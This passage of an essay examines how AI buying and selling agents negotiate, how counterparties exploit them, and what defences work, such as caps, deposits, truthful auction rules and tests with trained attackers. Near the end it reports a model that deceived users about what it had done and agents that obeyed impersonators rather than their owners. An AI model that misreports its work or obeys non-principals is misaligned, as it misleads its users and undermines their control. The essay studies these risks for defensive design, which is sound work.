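In trade, knowing a partner's values can serve both cooperation and exploitation. Erdogan and colleagues had two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 exchange two kinds of goods. In one example, the agents knew only their own values, swapped one unit of each good and achieved half of the possible joint gain. When each also knew which good the other preferred, they swapped two units of each and achieved all of it. When they knew each other's exact values, one agent got two units in exchange for one. That agent gained more than before, but the joint gain fell to 75% of the possible total.

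Across many markets, the effect of exact values depended on the model and the rules. The table shows the share of the maximum joint gain that the agents achieved. In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time.

| Setting | Model | Knew others' rankings | Knew exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
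| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The auctions failed because agents asked for too much. Suppose an item costs a seller $40 and is worth $90 to a buyer. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid $80 and the seller ask $50, and they trade. If both know, the buyer may bid $45 and the seller ask $85, and no trade happens because neither can revise its price. In this case, accurate models of each other prevent a trade the agents would have made without them. A mediator could use the exact values to find the best trade without showing them to either agent, but it would then hold both sides' limits.

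In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect markets of agents to bring both unprecedented coordination and systemic economic risk. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists failure to coordinate as a danger alongside conflict and collusion, so making agents more suspicious can't be the whole remedy. According to 冷眸's account of Anthropic's experiments, greater scepticism suppressed correct dissent, while openness made manipulation easier.

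Anthropic's second market trial, *Project Swap* (2026), offers some support for a less worried view. Agents exchanged books for employees in six offices, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their own users. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Where partners are friendly, a better model of the user may help more than a better defence against being misled. But the participants were again colleagues, and nobody stood to profit from deceiving them.

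### Caps and identities

The simplest protection is a limit on what any one partner can take. When OpenAI introduced purchases in ChatGPT in 2025, it said its payment tokens worked only for specific amounts and merchants, as TechRadar's *You can now buy things through ChatGPT with a single click* reports. Such a token stops a merchant from charging more than the agent agreed to, but the merchant can still persuade the agent to accept a bad price.

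A cap on the price itself goes further. If the agent never pays more than $1 above a reference price, the trick in the example earns $1 instead of $3. The seller then needs 5,000 deals to cover the cost of its search, but with 100,000 copies it still makes a $95,000 profit. A limit on total losses across all copies works better. If the developer stops dealing with unfamiliar sellers once suspected overcharges reach $5,000, the search is no longer profitable on average. Both limits hurt honest sellers when costs rise. If the market price rises by $4, an agent with a $1 cap buys nothing until its reference price catches up.

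Identity checks raise the cost of probing. Suppose each seller must leave a $200 deposit, which it forfeits if the platform blocks it for 20 suspicious negotiations. A search of 1,000 attempts then needs 50 identities, which raises its total cost from $5,000 to $15,000, but the seller recovers this after 5,000 deals. Because the seller pays for the search only once, it will still profit if there are enough copies of the agent to exploit. To prevent this, the deposit would have to grow with the seller's volume of sales, which would also tie up honest sellers' money and make it harder for new ones to start.

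Sellers with lasting identities also have future business to lose. Xie cites a study of customers who had recently bought an item for more than the firm later charged. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months, and the firm's most valuable customers reacted most. A buying agent could remember such price differences better than a person, provided the seller can't return under another name.

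A lasting identity disadvantages buyers because it lets sellers build a record of what each buyer will pay. Buyers are best protected when sellers keep lasting identities but buyers' own purchases can't be linked. Sellers have the reverse interest, and they also have a legitimate need to exclude buyers who cheat.

### Rules that make honesty pay

A platform can choose rules under which deception brings no advantage. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, an agent's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does. Suppose an item is worth $90 to an agent. Bidding $80 saves nothing if the highest rival bid is $65, and loses a profitable purchase if that bid is $85. Bidding $100 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $90 and $100, and then the agent overpays. The agent does best to bid $90 whatever it believes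 about its rivals, so a partner gains nothing by misleading it about those rivals.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, August 2026) proposes building such rules into Agent2Agent, a standard for messages between different companies' agents. The standard covers how agents find each other and exchange messages, but not whether the resulting negotiation is fair or efficient. Albayaydh and Zhao would add a program between the agents that blocks any message that breaks the rules, such as one that reveals a bid before the auction closes.

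Two small models each bid in the auction 30 times, and the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value of 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once and otherwise bid from 75 to 100. The errors made no difference because the next-highest value was 65, but a rival bidding 80 would have beaten a bid of 75. Anyone who watched only the outcomes would have concluded that both models were following their incentives.

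In a bargaining task with two goods, the fixed format raised the average joint gain from 68% to 76% of the maximum for Llama 3.1 and from 71% to 84% for Llama 4 Scout. Adding the checking program then raised one model's average and lowered the other's, each by about two percentage points or less, but made results more consistent. In a third task, three agents tried to divide up jobs and succeeded once in 24 attempts.

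Truthful bidding is also safe only if the auctioneer does not exploit the bids. Because it sees every bid, a dishonest auctioneer could add a fake one of $89 and make the winner pay $89 instead of $65. The fake bid can pass the proposed program's checks, which cover the format of messages and the payment formula. Even an honest auctioneer could use what it learns to set a minimum price of $89 the next time, which would reduce the agent's gain from $25 to $1. In repeated dealings, the rules therefore also have to limit who sees the bids and how they may use them.

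### Publishing a policy

Since sellers can study an agent's policy anyway, its developer might publish it. A seller who can see that the policy has no profitable weakness has no reason to probe it. But if the policy includes a price limit, sellers can raise their prices to that limit. For example, if buying agents announce that they will pay up to 5% above the lowest price they can find, a seller whose rivals charge $100 knows it can charge $105.

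An agent's policy of refusing demands is more credible when many copies of the agent are deployed. Suppose a seller demands an extra $3 for a purchase that would still leave the user $10 better off. Refusing costs that user $10, but giving in may lead the seller to make the same demand in 100,000 deals with copies of the agent, at a total cost of $300,000. The developer therefore has good reason to make the agent refuse, and sellers know it. But the user who loses the purchase may switch to an agent that gives in.

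Publishing a rule doesn't prove that the agent follows it, and even proof that it does may not settle a dispute. Xie analyses a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that both aim to split the gain equally but have different information. For example, an item costs $40 to supply. The seller's agent thinks it is worth $100 to the buyer and asks $70. The buyer's agent thinks it is worth $70 and will pay at most $55. They fail to trade, even though both are following the same fair rule and any price between $40 and $70 would benefit both sides by the buyer's agent's estimate.

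The disagreement here is about the value, so evidence for the $100 estimate might help, but proof that the seller's agent applied the rule correctly wouldn't. If the buyer's agent instead suspected the seller of ignoring the rule, proof that it had followed the rule would help. Xie finds that verification restores trade only when it covers the point in dispute. Verification can also harm the buyer, since evidence of a high value justifies a high price.

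### Testing with trained attackers

A developer can look for weaknesses before sellers do. In the example, a seller who expects $300,000 from a trick can afford 60,000 attempts at $5 each, so tricks that work less than once in 60,000 attempts aren't worth the seller's search. If the developer runs 180,000 simulated attempts and none succeeds, it can be 95% confident that the success rate is below one in 60,000. At ten cents an attempt, the test costs $18,000. With ten times as many deals, rarer tricks become profitable and the developer needs ten times as many attempts.

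This calculation assumes that sellers search no more cleverly than the test does. The Go attackers trained against KataGo's defences show that this assumption can fail badly. A trained exploiter is therefore a better test than random attempts, but a test that finds no weakness still covers only the methods the developer tried. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies in which researchers attacked agents, makes the related point that one concrete example is enough to demonstrate a weakness. Its tests included impersonation, and some agents obeyed people who were not their owners.

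Tests of a model's honesty towards its user don't answer the question either, because a model that is honest with its user may still be easy for a seller to exploit. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. That shows a developer can hold back a model because of test results. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, the announcement of its 2025 study, criticises developers for testing systems in isolation when those systems will soon interact.

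The developer also has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that an update could alter how agents bid or bargain without visibly changing the messages they exchange. A seller who kept a list of failed tricks could try them again on the new version.
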